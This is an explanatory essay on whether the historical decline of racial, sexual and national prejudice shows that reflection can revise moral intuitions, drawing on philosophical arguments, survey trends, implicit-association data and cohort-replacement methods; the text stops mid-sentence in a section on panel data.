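# The decline of racism, sexism and nationalism as evidence that reflection can revise moral intuitions

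## What is the argument from past prejudices?

Philosophers who ask whether people can change their most basic moral convictions often point to the decline of racism, sexism and nationalism. Many people once found it obvious that their own race or nation counted for more than others, or that men should govern women, and far fewer say so now. Some philosophers conclude that reflection and discussion can change convictions that seem self-evident, so they may also change the ones that seem self-evident today.

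One example of the older outlook comes from Henry Sidgwick, one of the most careful moral philosophers of Victorian England. In a passage reprinted in Peter Singer's *Outsiders* (2004), Sidgwick listed those to whom "we should all agree" that each person owes kindness: parents, spouse and children above all, then other relatives, benefactors, friends, neighbours and fellow-countrymen. He added that "perhaps" we owe more to people of our own race than to "black or yellow men". He may have been less sure of this than of the rest, but he still offered it as common ground among decent people, and hardly any moral philosopher would do so now.

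A judgement like Sidgwick's is a moral intuition, which is a judgement that something is right, wrong, good or bad that seems true at once, without conscious inference. A moral intuition may be incorrect. Sidgwick warned that people easily mistake a strong feeling for an intuition, and that repetition can make a mere opinion seem self-evident. Reflection here means deliberate reasoning about one's moral judgements, alone or in discussion with others.

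Moral change is any lasting shift in a group's moral beliefs, norms or practices, good or bad. Moral progress is moral change for the better. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, divide every claim of progress into a descriptive part (the change happened) and a normative part (it made things morally better). They call moral progress "robust" only if people exercise or improve their moral powers, such as moral reasoning and moral motivation. For example, European homicide rates fell about fiftyfold over five and a half centuries, and on one account they fell because strong states and growing markets gave people selfish reasons to keep the peace. If that account is right, Buchanan and Powell would welcome the change but would not call its early stages robust moral progress. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, also describe a broader usage, on which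 any morally desirable change counts. The broader usage suits the present question better because it leaves open whether reasoning caused the decline of prejudice. It even covers a single father who learns to be more patient with his children. However, Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves*, point out that most of the literature treats moral progress as a feature of whole populations, so a substantial share of the group must change its beliefs.

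### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intuitions that ranked people by race, sex or nation were once widespread and strong.
2. Those intuitions have weakened.
3. Reflection and discussion weakened them.
4. The result was morally better than what came before.
5. People's present intuitions about value resemble the old ones in the respects that matter.
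6. Therefore reflection and discussion can revise present intuitions too, and for the better.

A further premise is that this kind of revision happens quickly enough to make a difference. The premise matters to someone who hopes that a society will correct its values before a new technology transforms it, but not to someone who only wants to know whether intuitions are fixed.

On a weak reading of "can", a single person would prove that reflection can revise moral intuitions. Kumar and May describe a possible case in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation notorious for picketing military funerals. She left in 2012 after years of debate with people on Twitter who patiently pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. By her own account, she might never have changed her views without the arguments. Kumar and May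 concede that people can hardly tell by introspection alone whether reasoning, emotion or habit changed their minds. But even if Phelps-Roper is right about herself, the argument from past prejudices makes a much broader claim, about whole populations.

Singer's version in *Outsiders* is shorter and more cautious. Thinkers in many times and places found it intuitively obvious that people owe more to those of their own race or religion. If the strength of those intuitions was not sufficient reason to accept them, Singer argues, then the strength of present intuitions about fellow citizens is not sufficient either, and people need some other test. His test is whether an impartial observer could justify the preference. This argument does not need premise 3, because even if racism declined because of television or rising wages, the strength of an intuition would still be a poor guide to its truth.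 But the argument cannot support confidence that reflection will correct a bad intuition, which requires the historical evidence.

Laws, sermons and court rulings can help show how common the old intuitions were, but their writers often claimed to speak for everyone. In the 1857 ruling *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (reproduced by Teaching American History), Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that white people of the founding era had treated Black inferiority as "an axiom in morals as well as in politics" which nobody thought of disputing. Taney had a motive for saying this, since he used it to argue that Black Americans could not be citizens. Quakers in Pennsylvania had protested against slavery as early as 1688, and nobody had asked enslaved people for their views. The premise that these intuitions were common still holds, but it is safer to call them "widespread" than "universal".

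The best evidence that the old intuitions have weakened comes from surveys that ask the public the same question decade after decade. Splitting the results by year of birth helps researchers separate changes of mind within a generation from the effect of younger generations replacing older ones. Researchers can track individual changes of mind directly by surveying the same people repeatedly.

Causes are much harder to establish. Rehren and Blunden list three conditions that historical evidence would have to meet. The supposed cause and the change in moral belief must be correlated, the cause must come first, and a third factor, such as schooling or growing prosperity, must not have produced both. They add that the first condition has to hold for individuals. Knowledge of the relevant facts and new moral views can both spread in a country even if the people who learned the facts are largely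 not the people who changed their views.

No survey can establish that the result was better, because that is a moral claim and needs a moral argument. Buchanan and Powell start from particular cases that they expect people with a broad range of moral outlooks to count as improvements, including the reduction of racial discrimination and the recognition of women's equal rights.

Judging how closely present intuitions resemble old ones requires comparing their origins and how hard they are to change. Singer describes how the more radical early Israeli kibbutzim, which were socialist collectives, raised children communally and disapproved of parents who showed special love for their own. Mothers still crept into the nursery at night to kiss their sleeping children. Racial preference has proved easier to change than this preference for one's own children. The success of a campaign against one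 form of partiality is therefore weak evidence about the next, unless the two preferences have similar origins.

We can measure the pace of moral change by the time between when an argument first became available and when most people accepted its conclusion. Even defenders of moral reasoning expect this to take a long time. Kumar and May compare moral arguments to avocado trees, which can take many years to bear fruit.

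### How reflection revises an intuition

The simplest way to revise a moral intuition through reflection is to apply a principle. A manager who believes that the best candidate should get the job, and who notices that he has passed over a better-qualified woman because a man "seemed right" for it, has a reason to distrust that impression. A particular case can also lead someone to revise a principle. Someone may agree that one should always do whatever saves the most lives, then hear of a surgeon who kills one healthy person to give his organs to five patients, and decide that the principle needs amending. In the general method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts principles and particular judgements to each other, giving up whichever seems less secure, until they fit. Nelson Goodman described a procedure of this kind for rules of inference in 1955, and in 1971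 John Rawls made it famous as a method for thinking about justice.

Kumar and May acknowledge that principles are open to interpretation, and that people interpret them to suit themselves. For example, many signatories of the American Declaration of Independence owned slaves and did not think the statement that all men are created equal ruled this out.

Consistency reasoning leaves people less room for evasion, because they compare one case directly with another and need no general principle. In Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar's account, roughly, a person who reacts differently to two cases looks for a difference between them that she herself regards as morally relevant. If she finds none, she can either revise the judgement she finds harder to defend, or live with the inconsistency and give up any claim to have a good reason for her reactions.

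A debunking argument casts doubt on an intuition by appealing to its origin. If a man feels revulsion at the thought of his daughter marrying someone of another race, and then realises that he would not feel it had he grown up elsewhere, he has some reason to trust the feeling less. Singer applies this reasoning to intuitions generally. He writes that some come from our evolutionary past and others from a particular cultural history, and that neither origin is a sound reason for making them the basis of morality. An argument this broad casts doubt on many other intuitions. The conviction that cruelty is wrong has a biological and cultural history too, so a debunker who wants to keep it must explain why it has a better history, or better support, than the revulsion does.

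Finally, people treat the conduct of others as evidence. Kumar and May call this social proof, and report that people in developing communities more readily abandon child marriage when they learn that others around them are abandoning it. A neighbour who makes sacrifices for a moral belief gives better evidence of conviction than one who only professes it. Kumar and May distinguish social proof from conformity, which is copying others in order to belong, though they grant that it is often unclear which of the two is happening. They also count unconscious inference as reasoning. That is a defensible use of the word, but it makes premise 3 much easier to satisfy. If most white Americans dropped a prejudice because their neighbours had dropped it, deliberate reflection may have had little to do with the change.

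### A worked example

Abraham Lincoln used consistency reasoning about race in a short piece, *Notes Regarding Slavery* (Papers of Abraham Lincoln; the editors date it to July 1854). He imagines a white man, A, who claims the right to enslave a Black man, B, but believes that nobody has the right to enslave A. To be consistent, A must name a difference that matters between the two cases.

A first says that he may enslave B because A is white and B is black. Lincoln replies that if the lighter may enslave the darker, A must be a slave to the first man he meets whose skin is fairer than his own. A then says he meant that whites are intellectually superior. Lincoln replies that by this rule A must be a slave to the first man he meets with a better intellect. Finally, A says that he may enslave B because it is in his interest. Lincoln replies that anyone who has an interest in enslaving A may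 then do so too.

A can find no further differences between himself and B, so he has to give something up. He could keep his rule and accept that others may enslave him. But in practice he is much more certain that nobody may enslave him than that he may enslave B, so he has to give up the supposed right to enslave B.

Lincoln treats colour as a matter of degree, but A could reply that what matters is membership of the white race, not shade of skin. This avoids the objection about fairer skin, but A must then explain why membership matters, and "it is my race" is a reason that members of any other race could use against him. He could instead appeal to a supposed fact, such as that Black people are unable to look after themselves. Logic alone cannot refute that claim. Accordingly, Campbell and Kumar hold, as Rehren and Blunden report, that consistency reasoning leads to progress when people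 also acquire more accurate beliefs about one another.

The example shows how narrow a revision can be. In 1858, four years after the likely date of these notes, Lincoln told an audience in Charleston, Illinois, that he did not favour the social and political equality of the races. He had rejected a right to enslave but still accepted much of the racial ranking that its defenders relied on.

### Singer's expanding circle

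The classic statement of the case for reason is Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). The title refers to a picture of moral progress in which concern for others starts with family and tribe, then widens to the nation and race, to all human beings, and eventually to every animal that can feel pleasure or pain.

Singer begins with evolution. Early humans, like other social animals, helped their kin and returned favours. Once they could talk and reason, they could ask each other to justify their actions, and a whole group will not accept a justification that appeals only to the speaker's own advantage. Suppose a woman takes nuts that others have gathered but lets nobody take hers. When the others ask why, she may say that her skill as a warrior entitles her to a larger share. The reason is self-serving, but it has an impartial form, since anyone who fights as well can claim the same share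 and she must take less if her skill declines.

So far, this impartiality extends only to members of the group. Singer himself asks why the need to justify oneself to fellow members should lead any further, since a group often does better by ignoring outsiders' interests. He answers by comparing reasoning to an escalator, because whoever steps onto it cannot know in advance where it will end. A person is inconsistent if she accepts that "it benefits me" is no justification within her society but thinks that "it benefits my society" is a perfectly good one between societies. Singer argues that, insofar as beings reason, they will not accept such a conflict.

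The argument establishes at most where a consistent reasoner would end up. Whether reasoning has moved actual societies in that direction is a historical question, for which Singer offers illustrations. The law in much of Europe once barred foreigners from inheriting property. The French National Assembly abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that gave French people the same right, and France removed this limit in 1819. England did not give foreigners equal rights of inheritance until 1870. These changes fit the direction Singer describes, but they came slowly, with eighty years between the first French reform and the English one.

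His other illustration comes from *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race in the United States by the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. Myrdal observed that people constantly criticise each other's moral views, both in the family and in politics, and that someone always appeals to the more general values, those about all human beings, because every group professes them. Open discussion therefore exposes contradictions that people would not have chosen to notice on their own. Myrdal did most of his research before the Second World War, well before the civil rights movement's victories, so he was not explaining an outcome he already knew. That gives his observation some weight, but it is not a test of what caused the later change.

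The image of a widening circle fits some prejudices better than others. Foreigners and people of other races were often outside the group to which people felt they owed anything. Women were inside it, in every family and tribe, but men still ranked them lower. Campbell and Kumar distinguish inclusive progress, which admits outsiders, from egalitarian progress, which reduces domination. Singer notes a similar problem in the male bias of the eighteenth-century appeal to "brotherhood". But his argument against egoism within the group bears more directly on sexism than the image of the circle does.

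Other philosophers accept much of this history but doubt that reflection caused the changes. Jamieson (2002), in *Is There Progress in Morality?*, finds the spread of sympathy a more plausible explanation than the spread of reasoning. There is a separate dispute about whether widening the circle of moral concern is always an improvement.

### Direct and indirect causes

Rehren and Blunden distinguish two ways reasoning could have caused moral progress. It is a direct cause if so many individuals reason their way to a better belief that their changes of mind add up to a change in society. It is an indirect cause if only a few people do so, and the belief then spreads by other means, such as law, economic pressure, the prestige of those who hold it, or conformity.

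Most defenders of moral reasoning have the direct kind in mind, as in Myrdal's picture of argument at every level of society. The French inheritance reform looks more like an indirect case, because some legislators had absorbed Enlightenment ideas and the law then bound everyone, whether or not they were persuaded.

The distinction matters to the argument because prestige and conformity spread bad ideas as readily as good ones. If reflection works mainly through them, much depends on who is influential. Campbell and Kumar expect progress based on an appreciation of reasons to last longer than progress based on the influence of prestigious figures. Rehren and Blunden consider whether moral reasoning must explain a tenth of all changes of mind, or only a hundredth, to count as an important direct cause. They settle for a looser standard, under which it counts if the change would have slowed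 noticeably or stalled without it.

### What changes when an intuition changes

The claim that an intuition has weakened is also ambiguous. Imagine a white woman in Alabama in 1970 who tells an interviewer that all people are equal. After some thought, she concludes that a Black family should be free to buy the house next door, but she stiffens when a Black passenger sits beside her on the bus. Her principle, her considered judgement and her immediate reaction have changed to different degrees, and any of them could change without the others.

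Survey questions mostly capture stated principles and, if they are specific enough, considered judgements. Psychologists try to measure immediate reactions by testing how quickly people associate a group with good or bad words. These automatic associations are called implicit attitudes. In 2004, Singer asserted that white Southerners no longer think twice about sharing a bus seat with a Black passenger. This is a claim about immediate reactions, which he presented as common knowledge, without measurements.

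This matters for the argument from past prejudices because an intuition is, by definition, a judgement that seems true immediately. If the woman on the bus still feels that something is wrong but tells herself that nothing is, reflection has overruled her intuition without revising it, just as a person who knows that a half-submerged stick is straight still sees it as bent. Her daughter, who grows up hearing the principle and riding integrated buses, may never acquire the reaction. The intuition would then disappear from the family, although neither of them had reasoned it away.

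## How much have racist and sexist attitudes declined?

In September 1958 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of "marriage between White and Colored people", and 4% approved while 94% disapproved. When Gallup asked about "marriage between Black people and White people" in July 2021, 94% approved and 4% disapproved.

Approval of interracial marriage was 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the last state bans. It rose to 36% in 1978 and was 48% in both 1991 and 1994. It first passed half in 1997, at 64%, and reached 87% in 2013. Gallup changed its wording over the years (from 1968 to 1978 it asked about "Whites and non-Whites"), so the early and later figures are not strictly comparable, but no rewording could explain a change of ninety points. White Americans account for most of the change. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at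 New High of 94%* (2021) reports that approval among white adults was 17% in 1968 and 93% in 2021. Between 1991 and 2021, approval rose from 33% to 93% in the South and from 27% to 91% among people aged 50 and over, though many of the people in that age group in 1991 had died by 2021.

### Race: principles, explanations and remedies

The General Social Survey (GSS), which researchers at the University of Chicago have run since 1972, includes a question about housing. Respondents choose between a law that lets homeowners refuse a buyer because of race and a law that forbids it. Approving of other people's marriages requires no sacrifice, but this question sets racial equality against the freedom to sell one's property as one wishes, which many Americans also value. Downey reports in *You Would Choose Now* that about 65% chose the law allowing refusal in 1973 and fewer than 20% did in 2024.

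Answers to other GSS questions changed in the same direction. In 1973, more than 40% of respondents agreed that white people had a right to keep Black people out of their neighbourhoods, and fewer than 10% did in 2002. By 2002 only 12% wanted laws against interracial marriage, and by 2010 fewer than 4% said they would not vote for a qualified Black presidential candidate from their own party.

The GSS then dropped these three questions, for good reasons. If 4% of respondents give the racist answer to a question, and 1% do so only because they misunderstood it, a quarter of the racist answers are mistakes. A question written in the 1970s can also offend people who hear it today. But a series that ends once the racist answer becomes rare cannot record a later revival. Downey therefore turns to Gallup, which found 4% opposed to interracial marriage in 2021 and about 3% unwilling to vote for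 a Black candidate in 2019, so on these questions, at least, opinion had not turned back by then.

Since 1977, GSS interviewers have asked why Black Americans have, on average, worse jobs, incomes and housing than white Americans. Over the whole period, the share of respondents who blamed inborn ability or a lack of motivation fell. In the most recent data, however, fewer also blamed discrimination, and Downey sees signs that people born after 1990 are more inclined than those born somewhat earlier to believe in inborn differences. He words this cautiously, and the youngest cohorts have the fewest interviews, but the possible shift matters because the old racial ranking rested on that belief.

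Questions about remedies are a poor guide to prejudice, because someone who considers no race superior may still object to racial preferences in hiring. The answers also depend on wording. Opposition to "preferential hiring and promotion" of Black people remains high in the GSS, while 62% of Gallup's respondents in 2021 favoured "affirmative action programs for racial minorities", up from 47% in 2001. Morgan (2022) found that, among white adults in the GSS, support for such measures had grown substantially in recent years beyond the effect of generational replacement, while prejudice and bigotry had fallen only slightly beyond that effect.

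*New thinking about generational change about race* (2026) summarises less encouraging findings by the political scientists DeSante and Smith. Millennials (Americans born roughly between 1981 and 1996) have given up what researchers call old-fashioned racism, the open belief in racial inferiority and segregation. They are somewhat more likely than older Americans to say that whites have advantages and that racism angers them, but on most other measures the differences are small. This fits the GSS record fairly well. Americans have abandoned the claim that one race is superior to another much more thoroughly than they have agreed on what equality requires.

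### Women at work and in office

When Gallup first asked about a woman president, in 1937, it asked whether people would vote for one "if she were qualified in every other respect", which treats her sex as a missing qualification. One third said yes, both then and in 1945. By 1949 Gallup was asking about "a generally well-qualified person for president who happened to be a woman", nominated by the respondent's own party, and 48% said yes. Some of that 15-point rise may be due to the politer question. The change in wording doesn't explain the later rise, in which support reached 52% in 1955, passed 90% in 1999 and peaked at 96% in 2011. Support was 93% in 2020 and still above 90% in January 2024, according to Gallup's *Felonies, Old Age Heavily Count Against Candidates*.

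The early polls also show how selective the old intuition was. In the same year, 64% of Americans said they would not vote for a woman as president, but 66% said they would let women serve on juries. Many people objected to women in command but had no general objection to women in public life.

In 1936 Gallup asked whether a married woman should earn money in business or industry "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". Only 18% approved. Unemployment was high, and some of the others may have been thinking about how to share scarce jobs, though pollsters do not seem to have asked a similar question about men with wealthy wives. Approval had reached 55% by 1969. When YouGov asked 1,119 American adults the question in October 2025, 88% approved.

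The series on women described so far resemble those on race, but the most informative GSS item on gender roles does not. It asks people whether everyone is much better off "if the man is the achiever outside the home" while the woman looks after house and family. The yearly counts in *fefam*, the item's documentation page, show that 66% of those who gave an opinion agreed in 1977, 48% in 1985 and 35% in 1994. Agreement then rose slowly to 41% in 2000, fell to 26% in 2018 and 20% in 2021, and rose again to 24% in 2022 and 30% in 2024. These percentages are calculated from raw counts, without the weights that survey researchers normally apply, but the result for 2016 agrees with the 27% in *Attitudes on Women's Roles in the Home*, a profile from Bowling Green State University.

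The ten-point rise over three years starts from a doubtful figure, the 20% recorded in 2021. The pandemic forced the GSS to conduct most of that year's survey online instead of face to face, and people may answer differently online than they would to an interviewer. The rise from 2022 to 2024 is harder to dismiss, because about 2,200 people answered in each year and chance alone would rarely move the figure by six points. But a rise of the same size in the late 1990s did not last. Even after the latest increase, agreement is less than half what it was in 1977.

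### Are young men turning against equality?

Journalists have linked such figures to a supposed revolt of young men, but the evidence for one is mixed. Richard Reeves and Allen Downey, writing for the American Institute for Boys and Men in July 2024, before that year's GSS results came out, argued that the survey shows no turn against gender equality among young men. They also warned against treating doubts about feminism as opposition to equality. In a 2016 British poll, 9% of women called themselves feminists, while another 65% believed in equality but declined the label. The Argument's *The bros are more liberal than you think* draws on a February 2026 survey of 3,003 registered voters. On every question about changing gender norms, younger men gave more progressive answers than men of their fathers' and grandfathers' generations.

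UC Irvine's *Gen Z is more progressive than millennials, except in one crucial way* (2026) describes contrary findings by Michael Tesler, John Sides and others. Young Republicans of both sexes are moving towards traditional gender roles, and young men as a whole are becoming more conservative. This is compatible with younger generations being less traditional than older ones, because a young man today can be less traditional than his father but more traditional than men his age were ten years ago.

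Some often-quoted results measure something other than racist or sexist attitudes. *The Politics of Progress and Privilege* (Cox and Hammond, 2024) reports that most American men no longer think the country needs to make gender equality a priority. A man can say this because he thinks women should have less, or because he thinks they already have as much as men. In a Pew Research Center survey (2024), 81% of Americans did not think that women's gains had come at men's expense. Among Republican men, 31% thought they had, compared with 16% of Democratic men.

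However, young adults may be less accepting of married women working than older people are. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 85% of adults under 30 approved of married women having jobs, compared with 94% of people over 65.

Attitudes have also changed unevenly outside the United States. Pavelea and Matysiak (2026) found that young adults' views on the employment of women and mothers had converged, but found no comparable shift in attitudes to men's roles. People have apparently accepted women taking on men's traditional roles more readily than the reverse.

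### What people do not tell interviewers

Survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. If racism becomes disreputable faster than it becomes rare, surveys will exaggerate its decline. In the past, the same bias could have led people to hide tolerant views. A white Mississippian who saw nothing wrong with interracial marriage in 1958 had good reason not to tell a stranger, so true approval may have been higher than 4%. In both cases, part of the measured change would be a change in what people are willing to say. A change in norms about acceptable speech is still a moral change, but it does not show that an intuition has weakened.

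Traditional views about gender have recently become more common. In Pew surveys, the share of Republicans who think society is too accepting of men in roles typical of women rose from 18% in 2017 to 28% in 2024. An article in IPS Journal considers whether these people changed their minds or merely stopped hiding an old opinion, and favours the first explanation. It argues that if people had only become more willing to state their views, other attitudes about gender should have shifted too, such as views on how much discrimination women face, but those did not. This suggests a change of mind, though people may become less embarrassed about some topics before others.

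Pollsters can also ask people about the views of others. In a September 2025 poll of 801 registered voters for American University, which The Independent reported, nearly one in five said that they or someone close to them would not vote for a woman as president. Among women under 50, the figure was about a quarter. Only a few per cent tell Gallup the same about themselves, but the two numbers measure different things, since several respondents to the American University poll could have the same person in mind. The same weakness affects a YouGov result in which 31% of men said that most men they know think themselves better than women.

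List experiments avoid this double counting. Researchers show one random group a few harmless statements and ask only how many of them each person agrees with. A second random group gets the same question about the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I would never vote for a woman". If the second group's average is higher by 0.1, about 10% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has had to admit it. But even with a thousand people in each group, chance can easily move the estimate by several percentage points, so the method can detect a widespread hidden prejudice but can hardly tell whether 3% or 8% of people still hold it.

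### Measuring automatic associations

Psychologists have tried to measure racial attitudes without asking people to report them. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a person sorts faces and words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, she uses one key for white faces and pleasant words, and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words. In another round, Black faces share a key with pleasant words. If she is faster in the first round, psychologists count this as an automatic association of white people with good. Her score, called D, is the difference between her average times in the two rounds divided by the standard deviation of all her response times. A D of zero means the pairing made no difference to her average time. If she averages 800 milliseconds in the first round and 900 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300, her D is 100/300, or 0.33, which is about the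 American average for race in 2007.

Almost everything known about long-term trends in these scores comes from Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take the test and report their preferences on a seven-point scale. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have analysed its American data every few years. Their first study, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2019), covered 4.4 million tests and found that associations about sexual orientation, race and skin tone moved towards neutrality between 2007 and 2016. Associations about age and disability did not, and those about body weight moved away from it. Before this study, many researchers thought that automatic associations could hardly change.

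The fourth instalment of *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* found that between 2007 and 2020, the implicit preference for straight over gay people fell by 65%, and the implicit preferences for white over Black people and for light over dark skin each fell by about a quarter. Self-reported racial preference fell by 98%.

Stereotypes about the sexes changed more slowly. Charlesworth's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology covers 1.4 million tests taken between 2007 and 2018. The automatic association of men with careers and women with family weakened by 13%, and that of men with science and women with the arts by 17%. Self-reported versions of these stereotypes weakened by 19% and 14% respectively. The trend was in the same direction in most countries with enough data. At these rates, the career stereotype would take at least another 134 years to disappear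 and the science stereotype at least 37. These estimates extrapolate from twelve years of data, so they are best taken as a rough indication that change is slow.

The IAT has limits that matter for the argument from past prejudices. Psychologists dispute how well it measures any one person. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) acknowledges this dispute and defends the test as a measure of whole populations, whose average scores correlate with other important outcomes. The test also cannot separate a person's own feelings from associations she has picked up from her culture. Someone who has watched many films with Black villains may be slow to pair Black faces with pleasant words even if she thinks the films unjust. On race, IAT scores and reported preferences correlate at only 0.31.

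Above all, the IAT measures associations, which may contribute to moral intuitions but are not moral intuitions or judgements themselves. The average respondent shows a stronger automatic preference for young over old people (0.44) than for white over Black people (0.27), yet presumably few respondents believe that old people have weaker rights.

### The reversal after 2020

Based on the earlier trends, Charlesworth and Banaji had forecast further declines. The 2026 draft study adds 2.5 million American respondents from 2021 to 2024. In those years, bias grew on all seven topics tested, on both kinds of measure. The figures below are trend values from Charlesworth and colleagues. Positive numbers mean a preference for white, light-skinned or straight people, and reported preferences run from −3 to +3.

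| Measure | 2007 | Start of 2021 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, race | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Implicit, skin tone | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Implicit, sexuality | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Reported, race | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reported, sexuality | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Some of these changes are smaller than their percentages suggest. Reported racial bias rose by only 0.03 on a scale six points wide, which is a 79% increase because the starting point was almost zero. The change was also towards neutrality, since the average respondent at the start of 2021 reported a very slight preference for Black people. The implicit measures give better grounds for concern, because the average response was already biased and became more so. Even so, the increase reversed no more than a fifth of the decline in implicit racial bias since 2007, and about a twentieth of the decline in implicit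 bias about sexuality. The skin-tone result is less secure because the website changed that test in 2023.

The forecasts were wrong about the direction of change, most clearly for implicit bias about sexuality, which was forecast to fall by another 44% but rose by 9%. They were less wrong about the size of the change. For implicit racial bias, every monthly average from 2021 to 2024 stayed within the model's 95% prediction interval.

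The change among the young is the most surprising part. Until 2020 they had been losing their biases fastest. After that their implicit racial bias rose from 0.23 to 0.26, while that of older respondents slipped from 0.28 to 0.27, so that a gap between the generations all but closed. On sexuality the young went from 0.02 to 0.07 and older people hardly moved. (The draft defines the young as under 20 in some places and under 25 in others.)

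Conservatives' reported preference for straight people grew by about a third, while liberals moved slightly further in the opposite direction. On race, however, liberals and conservatives moved the same way by similar amounts, as did young men and young women, so anger among young conservative men cannot explain the racial figures.

The respondents are volunteers, so their average bias may differ from the country's. Two thirds are women, their average age is about 30, and liberals outnumber conservatives by more than two to one. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the answers to keep the mix of sex, race, age, education and politics constant over the years, and they found the same trends among people taking the test for the first time. A change in who took the test is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal, though weighting cannot correct for unrecorded changes in why people took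 it.

Bias began rising again around the middle of 2020 on most implicit measures and about a year later on several of the self-reported ones. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that the pandemic, economic insecurity, political hostility and inflammatory talk online combined to cause the rise, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. A smaller reversal in 2016 faded within a year, but this one had lasted four years when the data ended. The rise is too small to overturn the claim that the old intuitions have weakened, but if the earlier fall is evidence that people can unlearn bias, the rise is evidence that they can learn it again.

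### Conduct

Behaviour has changed along with stated attitudes, which suggests that the change in attitudes is more than talk. Downey notes that marriages between Black and white Americans became more common as disapproval declined, and that Barack Obama could hardly have won two presidential elections if many voters had secretly refused to support a Black candidate. Pavelea and Matysiak note that women's employment has risen sharply since the 1960s in both rich and poor countries. That rise need not reflect a change in attitudes, though, since a wife may take a job because her family needs a second wage.

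The evidence from hiring is less encouraging. Researchers have sent employers invented applications that are identical except for the name, which is typical of either white or Black Americans. Applications with white-sounding names have repeatedly received more replies. An employer who discriminates in this way may sincerely tell a pollster that race should not matter, because he reads each application quickly and on its own and never sees the pattern in his choices. Votes and marriages are more deliberate and public, which may be why they have followed stated principles more closely.

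On race, stated principles changed most. Support for open discrimination collapsed over two generations, and the racial preferences that Project Implicit's volunteers reported had reached neutrality by 2020. As those reported preferences disappeared, the automatic association weakened by only about a quarter. For stereotypes about men and women, both what people reported and what the IAT measured weakened at about the same modest pace. Behaviour is harder to rank because it ranges from choosing a spouse to skimming applications. But the argument from past prejudices is about intuitions, and on race the quickest reactions measured so far have changed much less than the principles people profess.

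## Did people change their minds, or did generations replace one another?

Average opinion in a country can change completely without anyone changing their mind. Suppose everyone born before 1940 believes that men should govern women, nobody born later believes it, and nobody ever reconsiders. The belief will decline steadily as the older group dies, and disappear when its last member dies. Polls that interview a new sample each year will show the same decline that mass persuasion would have produced.

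Gallup and the GSS mostly interview different people each time, so their trends could come from people changing their minds or from generations replacing one another. The difference matters to the argument from past prejudices because its third premise is that reflection weakened intuitions people already held, and someone who never had an intuition has not revised it. Social scientists call it cohort replacement when the average view changes because older generations die and younger ones with different views reach adulthood. A cohort is the people born in the same year or span of years.

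### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose that 2% of adults die each year, that as many young people come of age, and that the newcomers are 40 percentage points more egalitarian than the people they replace. The average then rises by 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points a year, so a change of 50 points takes about 63 years.

Even this assumes that the gap stays at 40 points. At 2% a year, the whole adult population is replaced in fifty years, so the gap lasts only if each year's new adults are more egalitarian than the previous year's. If new adults stopped becoming more egalitarian today, the gap would shrink steadily to zero over the next fifty years, and the average would rise by only another 20 points.

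The same arithmetic shows that some Americans must have changed their minds about same-sex marriage. Rosenfeld reports in *Moving a Mountain* that support rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, or 1.7 points a year. If 2% of adults are replaced each year, replacement alone could produce that rise only if new adults were 85 points more favourable than the people who died. Nearly all the new adults would have had to support same-sex marriage and nearly all those who died would have had to oppose it, but young Americans were far from unanimous.

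### Age, period and cohort

A woman of 70 who disapproves of interracial marriage in 1990 may do so because she is old, because of what is happening in 1990, or because she grew up in the 1920s. Researchers call these age, period and cohort effects. They are hard to separate because a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. However much data researchers have, they cannot tell the three straight-line trends apart without a further assumption.

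A common method, which the sociologist Glen Firebaugh set out in 1989, settles for two parts instead of three. The researcher fits the equation

attitude = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

and multiplies b by the number of years between the first and last surveys. This gives the within-cohort part, the change that would have happened had nobody died or come of age. Multiplying c by the rise in respondents' average birth year gives the replacement part.

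Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this method to the share of Americans who consider sex between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all", which rose by 47 points between 1973 and 2018, from about 12% to 58%. Among people born in the same year, approval rose by 0.60 points per survey year, or 27 points over 45 years. In any given survey year, approval was 0.42 points higher for each later year of birth, and the average birth year rose by about 41 years, which adds 17 points. Within-cohort change therefore accounts for 58% of the total and replacement for 37%. The small remainder arises because the trends were not exactly linear.

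However, this method does not separate out the effect of age. If people become less tolerant as they grow older, b will be too low and c too high by the same amount, so the method will understate how far events changed minds and overstate how much the generations differ. A cohort's average can also rise without its members changing their minds. If tolerant people live longer, perhaps because they tend to be better educated, the average will rise as less tolerant members die.

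### Asking the same people three times

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey avoided some of these problems by using panels, in which interviewers return to the same people. Between 2006 and 2014 the GSS ran three panels, each of which questioned its members three times, about two years apart. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how a person arrives at an answer. In the active updating model, she starts from her previous answer and adds whatever has influenced her since:

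answer now = previous answer + new influences

Each change becomes the starting point for the next answer, so changes last. In the settled dispositions model she has a fixed baseline, and new influences move her away from it only for a while:

answer now = baseline + passing influences

Two interviews cannot distinguish the models, because a lasting change and a passing one look the same at the second interview. A third interview can. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they fade, both earlier answers are equally good evidence of the baseline. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

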